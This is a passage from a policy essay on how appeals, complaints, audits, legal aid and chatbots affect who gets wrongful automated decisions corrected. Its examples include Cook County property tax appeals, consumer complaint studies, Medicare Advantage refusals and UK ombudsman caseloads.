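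Liu's method compares Chicago before and after the reform, so it would also miss any advantage owners of expensive homes had in appeals if that advantage was just as large before 2021. The result shows that appeals didn't undo the reform, but appeals could still have been unfair all along.

Liu doesn't know which owners who didn't appeal had been overcharged. The study therefore can't give the number of wrongful decisions, which is the first term of the formula, or the share of each group's errors that appeals corrected.

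### Businesses against homeowners

Appeals look much more powerful once businesses are included. *A Broken Property Tax Appeals System* (Pappas, 2025), a study by the Cook County treasurer, estimated what everyone in the county would have paid without appeals. From 2021 to 2023, appeals cut businesses' valuations by $25.5 billion and homeowners' by $2.8 billion. Much of the tax that one owner avoids falls on the others, so businesses saved about $3.3 billion in tax, while homeowners paid $1.9 billion more than they would have without appeals.

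Homeowners in the richest areas appealed 46% of the time, and appeals raised their taxes by 5.2%. Those in the poorest areas appealed 11% of the time and paid nearly 9.8% more. Commercial owners appealed nearly 64% of the time, according to The Real Deal's *Chicago homeowners to pay majority of property taxes* (2025). With a shared tax, people who don't appeal help to pay for other people's successful appeals, whereas in the benefits example they are no worse off when others appeal.

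This doesn't contradict Liu, who compares homes with other homes, but it does suggest that appeals cancelled a different improvement, a shift of some of the tax from homes to businesses. *Cook County Homeowners Saved $1.9 Billion Under Fritz Kaegi's Reforms*, from the Cook County Assessor's Office, quotes a University of Chicago study which found that the office had made this shift and that the Board of Review's decisions on commercial appeals had "effectively undone those changes". The office is in a dispute with the Board, so it had a reason to publicise this finding. Some businesses may also have been right that their valuations were too high, and the treasurer's totals can't show how many were.

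The Assessor's Office and the Board may be able to fix part of this without more homeowners appealing. In the northern suburbs, appeals shifted less of the burden in the 2025 reassessment than in earlier ones, possibly because the two bodies agreed more about commercial values, according to the Cook County Assessor's Office's *North Suburban Homeowners See Slower Burden Shift in 2025 Reassessment* (2026).

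### Which problems regulators hear about

Regulators can't tell from complaints alone whether an area with few complaints has few problems or few people who report them. *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace* (Raval, 2018) addresses this by using nine US fraud cases in which the companies' own records showed who the victims were. Complaints per victim were 61% lower in an entirely Black area than in one with no Black residents. The corresponding gap for Hispanic residents was 43%.

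Raval thinks lower social trust explains the gap better than a lack of information. Someone who has lost thousands of dollars knows about the loss and has good reason to find out where to complain, but the gap was there in those cases too. Distrust of government in particular seems a less likely explanation, because complaints to the private Better Business Bureaus were skewed in a similar way.

Raw complaint counts can hide under-reporting. In Raval, *Which Communities Complain to Policymakers*, complaints per person are higher in heavily Black communities, so a regulator might conclude that it hears plenty from them. But after Raval adjusted 2015 complaints for differences in how likely people are to complain, the estimated rate of victimisation in heavily Black areas was more than triple that in areas with few Black residents.

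Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, measured under-reporting without a list of victims. They used reports that residents sent to New York's parks department about street trees. The first report shows that there is a problem, and further reports before the city responds show how readily people in that area report one. Suppose 100 fallen trees each lie there for ten days after the first report, and residents send 50 more reports in total during that time. That is one report for every 20 days a tree lies there, so the first report probably also took about 20 days. If they had sent 150 instead, the estimate would be about a week.

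One study found that some neighbourhoods reported problems such as fallen trees three times as fast as others, and that richer, whiter, denser and more educated areas tended to be faster. A city that deals with trees in the order people report them will therefore reach some areas later. The study's method counts duplicate reports of the same problem, which makes it hard to apply to AI decisions. Anyone walking past can report a fallen tree, but usually only the applicant sees a rejection.

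Handling complaints can also leave a regulator without time to investigate problems that nobody has complained about. For *GDPR in practice* (2024), the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed 70 people from the data protection authorities of all 27 member states. Most said that the law requires them to respond to every complaint, including petty ones, and that they lack the staff to do so. Some said that, as a result, their authority couldn't open investigations on its own initiative.

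Together, these studies support the argument's claims that harmed people complain at different rates, that complaints direct officials' attention, and that a large volume of complaints crowds out other work. But none of them compares the people harmed by AI systems with the people who complained. A regulator could make this comparison by taking an operator's records, having experts identify the wrongful decisions, and checking which of the people harmed had complained.

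### What developers and operators learn

Companies that fix their software in response to appeals have the same problem. Suppose the benefits software has two faults. It misreads payslips from one large employer, which affects the group that appeals often, and it misreads records of casual work, which affects the group that appeals less often. The developers have time to fix only one, and they choose the payslip fault because it led to 240 successful appeals, while the casual work fault led to 40. The casual work fault would have to be six times as common to produce as many successful appeals.

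The delay may be temporary. Once the developers have fixed the payslips, the remaining appeals will mainly be about casual work. But if each update brings new faults, those that affect the first group may keep taking priority.

There seems to be no direct evidence on whether AI developers learn from a skewed sample in this way. The closest evidence comes from online marketplaces, where studies cited by Raval found that eBay buyers typically don't leave negative reviews and that Airbnb guests under-report bad experiences. These studies show that feedback leaves out many bad experiences, but not that it leaves out some groups more than others. Liu mentions a study of a similar problem that doesn't involve complaints, in which a search advertising algorithm learned more slowly about Black names because it had less data on them. The disparity faded as data accumulated.

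Cook County's model largely avoids the problem because it learns from sale prices instead of appeals. People in every part of the county sell homes, whether or not their neighbours appeal. A company that screens job applicants has no comparable data on the people it rejects.

### Challenging the system instead of the decision

An essay in the online magazine Psyche, *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, argues that a right to individual appeals can make matters worse. Its example is an algorithm that predicts students' exam grades. If the algorithm favours wealthy schools, wealthy students are still the most likely to appeal a disappointing grade. Some will win corrections they don't deserve, and other wealthy students will keep their inflated grades because nobody appeals a grade that is too high.

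The essay also questions whether human review makes decisions more accurate. It cites research, going back to the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954, that found people tend to add mistakes when they adjust the output of even a simple statistical tool.

The essay instead proposes a right to "a well-calibrated instrument". People would challenge the tool's overall performance by asking how many errors it makes, who suffers them and whether a better design was available. The essay calls for a mandatory audit or an ombudsman to enforce this right, since lawsuits also depend on who is able to bring them.

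There is a strong argument that reviewing a system for faults helps people who don't appeal. In the benefits example, appeals correct 280 errors, mostly for one group. If a review found the fault behind half of the errors in each group and the office reopened the affected cases, it would correct 1,000 errors, the same number in each group. The reform in Chicago likewise helped owners of cheap homes who had never appealed.

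The argument about accuracy is weaker, and the essay's own example counts against it. In Michigan, the MiDAS system flagged 40,195 unemployment claims as fraudulent between 2013 and 2015, and about 85% of these flags were wrong. When people worked with the system, about 44% of flags were wrong. The essay calls this not much better than flipping a coin, but if 5% of claims are fraudulent, 95% of flags made by coin flip would be wrong. The people in Michigan also weren't hearing appeals, where a person can supply facts that the software never had, such as the reason for a gap in a CV.

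A right to challenge the system also requires someone with the capacity to use it. The overvaluation of cheap homes in Cook County became widely known through academic research and a newspaper investigation, both of which required data on thousands of sales. A repair that works once also may not work again. When the county extended the new model to the suburbs, Liu found no clear improvement in how it treated cheap homes relative to expensive ones. The northern suburbs had little to correct. In the southern suburbs, prices in the cheapest neighbourhoods had nearly doubled in five years and then stalled, so the new values there were too high. Liu concludes that auditors should check valuations when the market moves rather than at fixed intervals. Until the next audit, an owner with an inflated valuation has to appeal.

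### What individual appeals can reveal

Individual appeals can also reveal that a system is faulty. Auditors test for problems they have thought of, and someone who appeals may describe one they haven't. In Arkansas, cuts to particular people's home care led to the lawsuit that ended the algorithm's use. In *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions*, a case about a score used to screen tenants, a settlement approved in 2024 requires a third party to validate any new score before the company uses it. The requirement protects future applicants, even those who have never heard of the case.

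A skewed sample is much better for discovering a fault than for judging how common it is. Suppose a fault affects 20 people in the group that appeals 5% of the time. If they decide independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one appeals, compared with over 99% for 20 people in the other group. With 100 people affected, the chance is over 99% in both groups. So even people who rarely appeal will probably reveal a common fault, provided somebody looks for the cause and doesn't just correct the one decision.

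Often nobody identifies the pattern behind individual errors. An appeals officer may have no way to report it, and a company may quietly settle the claim that most threatens it, as Galanter observed. FRA found that some data protection authorities group similar complaints to save time. Grouping them by cause could also show which system is producing them. An authority could then sample that system's decisions to find out how common the fault is, instead of counting complaints.

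The Psyche essay is therefore right that individual appeals shouldn't determine which faults get fixed first. But abolishing appeals would remove a source of information. Even a well-calibrated tool will also be wrong about some people, and a person refused medical treatment needs a new decision before an audit is finished.

### Trust without protection

A right to appeal may reassure people who will never manage to use it. A notification duty that people can't enforce, like the one Gaikwad and colleagues found in North Carolina, may have the same effect. If reassured people check decisions less carefully and the second group's appeal rate falls from 5% to 4%, then under the formula the benefits office will correct 32 errors in that group's cases instead of 40.

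Some evidence suggests that visible safeguards earn trust whether or not they work. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) reports that people are more likely to trust an AI system if told that a human is involved, although research has found that people oversee such systems poorly. In an Australian survey, *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health* (2026), participants repeatedly asked for a doctor to check AI-generated summaries. They also wanted accountability for errors, so they expected a real check, but a patient can't easily tell whether the doctor read the summary or just signed it.

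People may even prefer the weaker safeguard. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites a 2021 study of designs that make people reach their own decision before they see the AI's recommendation. These designs reduced over-reliance, but people trusted and liked them less than designs without that requirement.

None of this research tests a legal safeguard that people can't enforce. To do so, researchers could randomly give applicants one of three notices. The first would say only that software helps make the decision, the second would add that a person oversees it, and the third would offer a review that the organisation must carry out by a set date. Each group's decisions would contain the same number of known errors, which the researchers would correct at the end. If the second notice raised trust about as much as the third but led to no more corrections than the first, people would be trusting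 a safeguard that didn't protect them. The researchers should report results separately for people with and without previous help with an appeal, because the third notice might mainly benefit those who already know how to use it.

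## Ways to give weaker parties more capacity

In the benefits example, appeals corrected 240 errors for the group that often appeals and 40 for the group that rarely does. The office could narrow this gap by asking less of the people it refuses. Alternatively, someone could give those people a way to test the software, an expert's help, or a chatbot to write the appeal. Each option leaves different people without help.

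### Asking less of the person

The benefits office could send every refusal to a second official without waiting for an appeal, so claimants would not need time, confidence or knowledge of the rules to get a review. If the second official found half of the wrongful refusals, the office would correct 500 in each group. Anyone still refused could appeal.

The main drawback is the cost, because the official also has to read all the correct refusals. In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers issued about 3.6 million refusals that nobody appealed. Reviewing each one for 15 minutes would take about 900,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 570 full-time reviewers. At $100 an hour, that is about $25 per refusal. The insurers would pay and probably pass some of the cost on to their members. An office with less money could review only the refusals that would do the most harm if wrong, plus a random sample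 of the rest.

There is little direct evidence on how well this works. Medicare Advantage's automatic outside review starts only after someone has appealed once. A second official could also agree with the first out of habit, as Cigna's doctors may have done when they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case. Hiding the first decision from her would help, but she would still work from the same file, so she might notice a misread payslip but not a fact that the form had no space for.

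The law could also make the operator prove that its decision was right, whereas normally a claimant who appeals has to show that it was wrong. For example, the law could cancel a refusal unless the operator produced the rule, the data and its reasoning within, say, 14 days. The work would then fall to the party that already has the records. Similarly, under EU discrimination law, once a claimant in court shows facts that suggest discrimination, the defendant has to disprove it.

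Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) argue in *Challenging the Machine* that an operator shouldn't be able to meet this duty just by showing that its software followed its own rules. If the law entitles a patient to medically necessary care, she must be able to prove the necessity with facts that the software ignores. Operators could also generate plausible justifications for every refusal at almost no cost, so someone other than the claimant would have to read at least some of them.

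Governments can prevent some disputes when they buy software. Landau and colleagues drew up 17 recommendations for US agencies after a January 2024 workshop with officials, technology companies and advocates. They recommend that contracts require suppliers to make decisions contestable and stop them from using trade secrecy to block a challenge. The system would have to give the same output for the same inputs, so that a claimant's lawyer could check what happened. Lawyers who handle appeals would help design the system, and the agency would test the appeals process on realistic cases before launch. In Idaho, where the state called its care formula a trade secret, terms like these might have saved the plaintiffs a lot of time.

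The agency pays for this through the contract price, and claimants benefit even if they have never heard of the contract. But the officials who write the contract have to know what to ask for, and Landau and colleagues say this expertise is hard to find. Their recommendations also built on an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. They are proposals, and no one has yet compared agencies that bought contestable systems with agencies that didn't.

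### A right to test the system

The man with the gap in his CV might want to know whether the gap was why he didn't get an interview. Stewart proposes a right to find out, which he calls "counterfactual interrogation". Within 30 days of a rejection, the applicant could ask for access to a test copy of the system, edit details of his application and see how his score changed. The company would have to use the version that rejected him for the test. If it hadn't kept that version, the law would presume in his favour. He would see his score, its margin of error and his ranking, but not how the model works inside.

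This is an untested proposal, and Stewart explains it with an invented case. Maria, 58, applies for a job as a senior engineer and scores 0.42 when she needs 0.60. She changes one thing at a time:

| Change to Maria's application | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.42 |
| Graduation year from 1991 to 2011 | 0.71 |
| Older programming tools replaced with newer ones | 0.69 |
| "25 years enterprise" replaced with "extensive full-stack" | 0.64 |
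| Name from Maria Gonzalez to Michael Gordon | 0.58 |

Any one of four results would give her grounds for an appeal:

- A change turns a rejection into an acceptance, or the reverse.
- A change moves her ranking by more than 15 percentile points.
- She is within 10 percentile points of the cut-off, and a change moves her by more than 5.
- At least three changes fit a known pattern of discrimination, such as lower scores for terms associated with age.

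The employer would then have to justify the difference. "We trained it on historical data and don't know why" wouldn't be good enough.

Maria's results are less clear than they look. An engineer who knows the newer tools may be better suited to the job, so the employer could defend that difference. Her new name changes both her apparent sex and apparent ethnicity, so she can't tell which one mattered. If she leaves "25 years" in an application that says she graduated in 2011, the system may react to the contradiction. Stewart accepts that people will disagree about which changes should make no difference, and leaves that decision to whoever hears the appeal.

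The thresholds are also too easy to meet if each person can run 50 tests. Stewart estimates that about 8% of changes would move someone's ranking by 20 points, and about 40% would move it by 10. If the tests were independent, a person who used all 50 would have a 98% chance of at least one 20-point shift (1 − 0.92⁵⁰), and the proposed threshold is only 15 points. Some of these shifts would reveal real faults. But if nearly everyone who keeps trying can find grounds for an appeal, having grounds is only weak evidence of a good case. Stewart also describes a standard set of 10 to 15 tests for characteristics such as race, sex, age and disability. Its results would be easier to interpret because every applicant would run the same tests.

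The main objection is that people would learn to game the system. Stewart replies that 50 tests cover less than 1% of the possible combinations in a typical application. This is a good answer to the worry that someone will copy the model, but applicants can game it without copying it. Maria learned from one test to leave out her graduation year, and she can tell her friends. This seems tolerable in hiring, since her graduation year shouldn't matter and an employer can check at interview whether she knows the tools she lists. It would be much worse in fraud detection, where criminals could learn what to avoid. Stewart would let only licensed representatives test those systems.

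He also points out that US housing groups have sent out matched pairs of testers since 1968 to detect discrimination, and that the gaming people feared never happened. But those testers were trained and worked for civil rights groups, and a hundred applicants with chatbots could pool 5,000 tests. Stewart suggests looking for coordinated patterns and limiting each person to 10 tests a month across all applications. At that rate, Maria would need five months to use her 50 tests.

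Companies could also cheat by making the test copy fairer than the real system, much as some carmakers programmed cars to pass emissions tests. Regulators would have to run surprise checks, and they may not have the staff to do so.

Companies would pay for the test copies. Stewart expects this to add less than 10% to the cost of deploying a system, partly because only about 4% of US consumers dispute their credit reports each year. The share of people who test AI systems could be far higher than 4% if a chatbot could request access and run the tests by itself. Stewart proposes plain-language reports, trained helpers in libraries and publicly funded testers for people who find this difficult, but he accepts that most people may still need a professional.

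### Experts whom someone else pays

In Germany, employees can elect a works council to represent them, and the employer pays its costs. A council that wants an outside expert normally has to show that it needs one. Since 2021, the Works Constitution Act has treated an expert as necessary whenever the council has to assess the introduction or use of AI. A council could therefore have an expert examine hiring software before the employer starts using it. The council and the employer still have to agree on the expert, the work and the fee, so an employer can delay the review by disputing the fee. It is unclear how often councils use this right or what the experts cost. Most German workplaces have no council, and job applicants can't vote in council elections.

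Legal aid, in which the state or a charity pays for a lawyer, can help people who have no employer to pay for one. Clients usually have to be below an income limit. Legal aid groups got the home care algorithm in Arkansas struck down, which also helped people who had never contacted them. But Landau and colleagues describe the capacity of free legal services as severely limited, and the number of people they can help depends on which cases the lawyers take. Suppose, as before, that a lawyer needs 60 hours to learn how a system works and 3 hours for each client. With 1,000 hours, she could help 313 people rejected by the same system, but only 15 people if each was rejected by a different one. Legal aid offices that shared their research on common systems could help many more people for the same money.

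A levy could make developers fund auditors without letting them choose who audits them. Each developer would pay into a fund, and a public body would choose and pay the auditors, so a developer couldn't dismiss one who found faults. If ten developers each earned $500 million a year, the threshold in the Illinois law, a levy of 0.2% would raise $10 million. At the salaries assumed earlier, this would pay for six auditors to spend four months at each company. The developers would still have a reason to lobby for a smaller levy.

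Some complaints bodies already charge the companies that people complain about. The Legal Ombudsman, which handles complaints about lawyers in England and Wales, has consulted on replacing its flat £400 fee with a "polluter pays" system, according to Today's Conveyancer. A law firm would pay £200 if it settled early, £750 after an investigation and £1,500 if the case needed an ombudsman's decision. It would pay another £400 if it hadn't given the client a final response within eight weeks. Settling early would cost a firm £1,300 less than waiting for a decision, so clients with good complaints might get their money sooner. Firms might also settle some bad complaints because fighting them would cost more.

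Charging the complainant's side is riskier. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service is free for consumers, but it began charging professional representatives in 2025 because some had brought large numbers of poorly evidenced cases. Representatives brought 4,300 cases from July to September that year, down from about 37,100 a year earlier, and those cases were more likely to succeed, according to IFA Magazine's *Financial Ombudsman Service continues to see a fall in cases*. The share of cases that representatives withdrew or abandoned fell from over a third to just under a fifth, according to The Independent's *Financial ombudsman sees steadier complaint levels after ‘extraordinary demand’*.

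The fee seems to have discouraged weak cases. But the figures imply that cases from consumers acting alone rose only from 36,600 to 42,000, so there were about 27,000 fewer cases overall. A pause in the handling of motor finance complaints may explain around 7,000 of these. If a tenth of the other 20,000 would have succeeded, about 2,000 people lost out in three months.

### Help from a chatbot

Chatbots are the cheapest of these measures for the person complaining, and many people already use them. Wrigleys Solicitors' *How Can Academy Trusts Proactively Prepare…* (2026), a law firm's guide to parents' complaints about schools, cites Legal Ombudsman research published in October, which found that 54% of people who had made or considered a formal complaint about a regulated service had used AI in the process. A survey by the legal charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab found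 that only one in six people with a recent legal dispute had used a chatbot to discuss it or draft complaints, according to New Law Journal's *JUSTICE research finds AI chatbot chaos* (2026). The surveys covered different groups, and JUSTICE had finished collecting its data by January, so use may also have grown since then.

Both surveys found that younger people were more likely to use AI. The Legal Ombudsman also found much higher use among people with more education and higher incomes. Chatbots could still make the most difference to people who find writing hard. Lesley Horton, the chief property ombudsman, says AI can turn a muddled account into a coherent one. In *The Property Ombudsman’s view*, she also warns that it can make a complaint look more formidable without making it sounder. People who get wrong advice from a chatbot may have no clear way to complain about it, according to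 the Legal Services Board's *AI tools show real promise to increase access to legal services*.

The best data on results come from US federal courts. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, examined about 2.8 million civil cases. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, people without a lawyer brought 11.3% of them. Since then, they have brought 16.9%, and the share was still rising in 2025. The number of cases they brought rose from 4,152 to 6,423 a quarter, while the number brought by lawyers fell slightly.

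Cohen-Sasson couldn't see who had used AI, so the study flags complaints with typical features of chatbot prose, such as sentences of similar length. The flagged complaints cited more law, but courts dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others. Among cases that ended in a clear judgment, plaintiffs with flagged complaints won 6.4%, compared with 8.4% for other plaintiffs, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These results don't show that chatbots harm good cases, because people may turn to chatbots after lawyers have rejected a weak case, and many recent cases haven't finished yet.

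The growth comes mainly from better-off people. The share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver, which courts give to those who can't afford the filing fee, fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. But because the total grew so much, the number with a waiver probably rose too, from about 1,760 to 2,310 a quarter. The number without one rose from about 2,400 to 4,120.

A tool can also lead to more corrections even if it lowers the success rate. Some tools now draft appeals against refused insurance claims. If they doubled the appeal rate in Medicare Advantage to 23%, and the overturn rate fell from 80.7% to 60% because people appealed weaker cases, insurers would reverse about 566,000 refusals a year instead of 380,000. An advertised success rate therefore means little without knowing how many people appeal and how they fare without the tool. For example, users who win 80% of their appeals with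 a tool do no better than Medicare Advantage patients and doctors did in 2024.

### When complaints take longer to read than to write

These extra corrections depend on someone having time to consider the appeals. *AI clog* (Media Drum World, 2026) cites a lawyers' representative, quoted in the Guardian, who says a typical complaint to a UK council has grown from about two pages to around 20. Many complaints cite laws that are irrelevant, foreign or invented, and staff have to check them. Councils get no extra money when complaints rise. Between April and June, new single claims at employment tribunals were up 28% on the previous year, and 70,000 were still open at the end of June.

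AI is only part of the explanation. The Financial Ombudsman Service expects 228,600 new complaints this financial year, 15% more than it budgeted for, and attributes this to both AI and the cost of living, according to LBC's *Cost of living and AI behind rising complaints, says financial ombudsman*. Complaints to the regulator of solicitors were 80% higher in late 2025 than a year earlier, and those to the Legal Ombudsman 37% higher, according to Mondaq's *AI Led Complaints In The Disciplinary Context*. Legal Futures' *Legal Ombudsman receives record number of complaints* reports that neither body could identify the reason for its increase, and nor could the regulator of barristers.

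Even modest increases in the number of complaints and the time each one takes can overwhelm a complaints body. Suppose an ombudsman's office has 20,000 hours a year and receives 1,000 complaints that take 20 hours each, so it just keeps up. Then complaints rise by 15%, and each one takes 20% longer. The office now receives 1,150 complaints a year and finishes 833, down from 1,000. After two years, 634 people are waiting, and a new complainant waits about nine months before anyone looks at the case. The delay also affects people who wrote two clear pages themselves. In October 2025, the public services ombudsman for Wales told a committee that her office had reached capacity and was queuing new cases (Haines, *Watchdog ‘stretched to limit’ amid deluge of complaints*).

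Complaints bodies can respond to AI-written complaints by making it harder to complain. TechRadar's *'Everyone's got a free lawyer'* suggests that the effort of writing used to filter out spurious complaints. It must also have filtered out valid complaints from people without the time or skill to write them. One Welsh council thinks AI contributed to a rise in second-stage complaints about its social services from 4 to 20. Lewis's *Social services see increase in complaints written by AI* reports that 14 of the 19 outcomes the council recorded were at least partly in the complainant's favour. These numbers are small, and nobody knows which complaints involved AI, but making it harder for everyone to complain could have stopped some of those 14.

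Some ways of filtering complaints do less harm than others. National Law Review's *Managing AI Complaints* describes court fees in England and Wales, which run from £35 to £10,000, as an effective filter. But unless the court waives the fees, they discourage poor people most. A short form that asks what happened and what the person wants takes an honest complainant little effort, and a phone line helps those who can't manage the form.

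AI-written complaints can also make the rate of challenges less informative to operators. Landau and colleagues want agencies to treat a high rate as a possible sign of a faulty system. Once a chatbot can write a challenge in seconds, a high rate may only mean that a system's users are young and comfortable with technology. An agency would have to look at why challenges succeed instead of counting them.

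### When both sides automate

Companies can also use AI to answer complaints. The head of South Africa's National Financial Ombud said in The Citizen's *AI is dumping 150-page complaints on finance ombud’s desk* that the office receives complaints of 150 pages or more, and that the financial institutions use AI to write their replies. If each side sends 150 pages, a caseworker who reads a page every two minutes needs ten hours to read one exchange.

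A caseworker could ask an AI system to summarise both sides of a dispute. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman in England already offers an AI assistant that explains to complainants how to complain, and it is considering AI for administrative work. Its staff will still make every decision, according to its announcement, *Introducing the new virtual assistant*. But a caseworker who decides from a summary is herself reviewing AI output, and she may never learn of a letter that proves the claim if the summary leaves it out.

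The evidence on such tools is mixed. AI help made people who checked default judgments more accurate overall but slightly less accurate when the AI was wrong. The Hugging Face investigators took a while to notice some of their AI readers' mistakes. Tools are safest for questions whose answers staff can check in seconds, such as whether a cited case exists or a letter arrived before the deadline.

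Automating both sides doesn't make them equal either. An insurer's system can draw on the patient's whole file and on thousands of earlier appeals, while her chatbot has only the information she gives it. The insurer can also answer a hundred letters as easily as one. Neither side can automate the decision of an independent person who can overturn the refusal, so everyone competes for that person's time.

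### Who still goes without help

| Measure | Who pays | What the person has to do | Who still goes without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic review, a duty to justify, contestable design | The operator | Nothing for the review, though she may have to answer a poor justification | People whose case rests on facts missing from the file |
| A right to test the system | The operator, with public money for helpers | Ask within 30 days and understand the report | People who don't know that software judged them |
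| Paid experts | Employers, the state or a levy on companies | Belong to a group with an expert, or find a lawyer with time | People without a works council, or just above the income limit for legal aid |
| AI assistance | Mostly the body that has to answer | Describe the problem and check the draft | People who don't use AI, and everyone stuck in the queue |

In the group that rarely appeals, 950 of the 1,000 people the benefits office wrongly refuses never contact it again. A better chatbot or a right to test the software would help only those it prompted to act. Automatic review would reach all of them, so an office that can afford only one measure should probably start there. To make up for the main weakness of automatic review, the second official could phone the claimant when something in the file looks odd. A ten-minute call would cost more than reading the file alone, but the claimant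 could explain a gap in her records without having to write an appeal.
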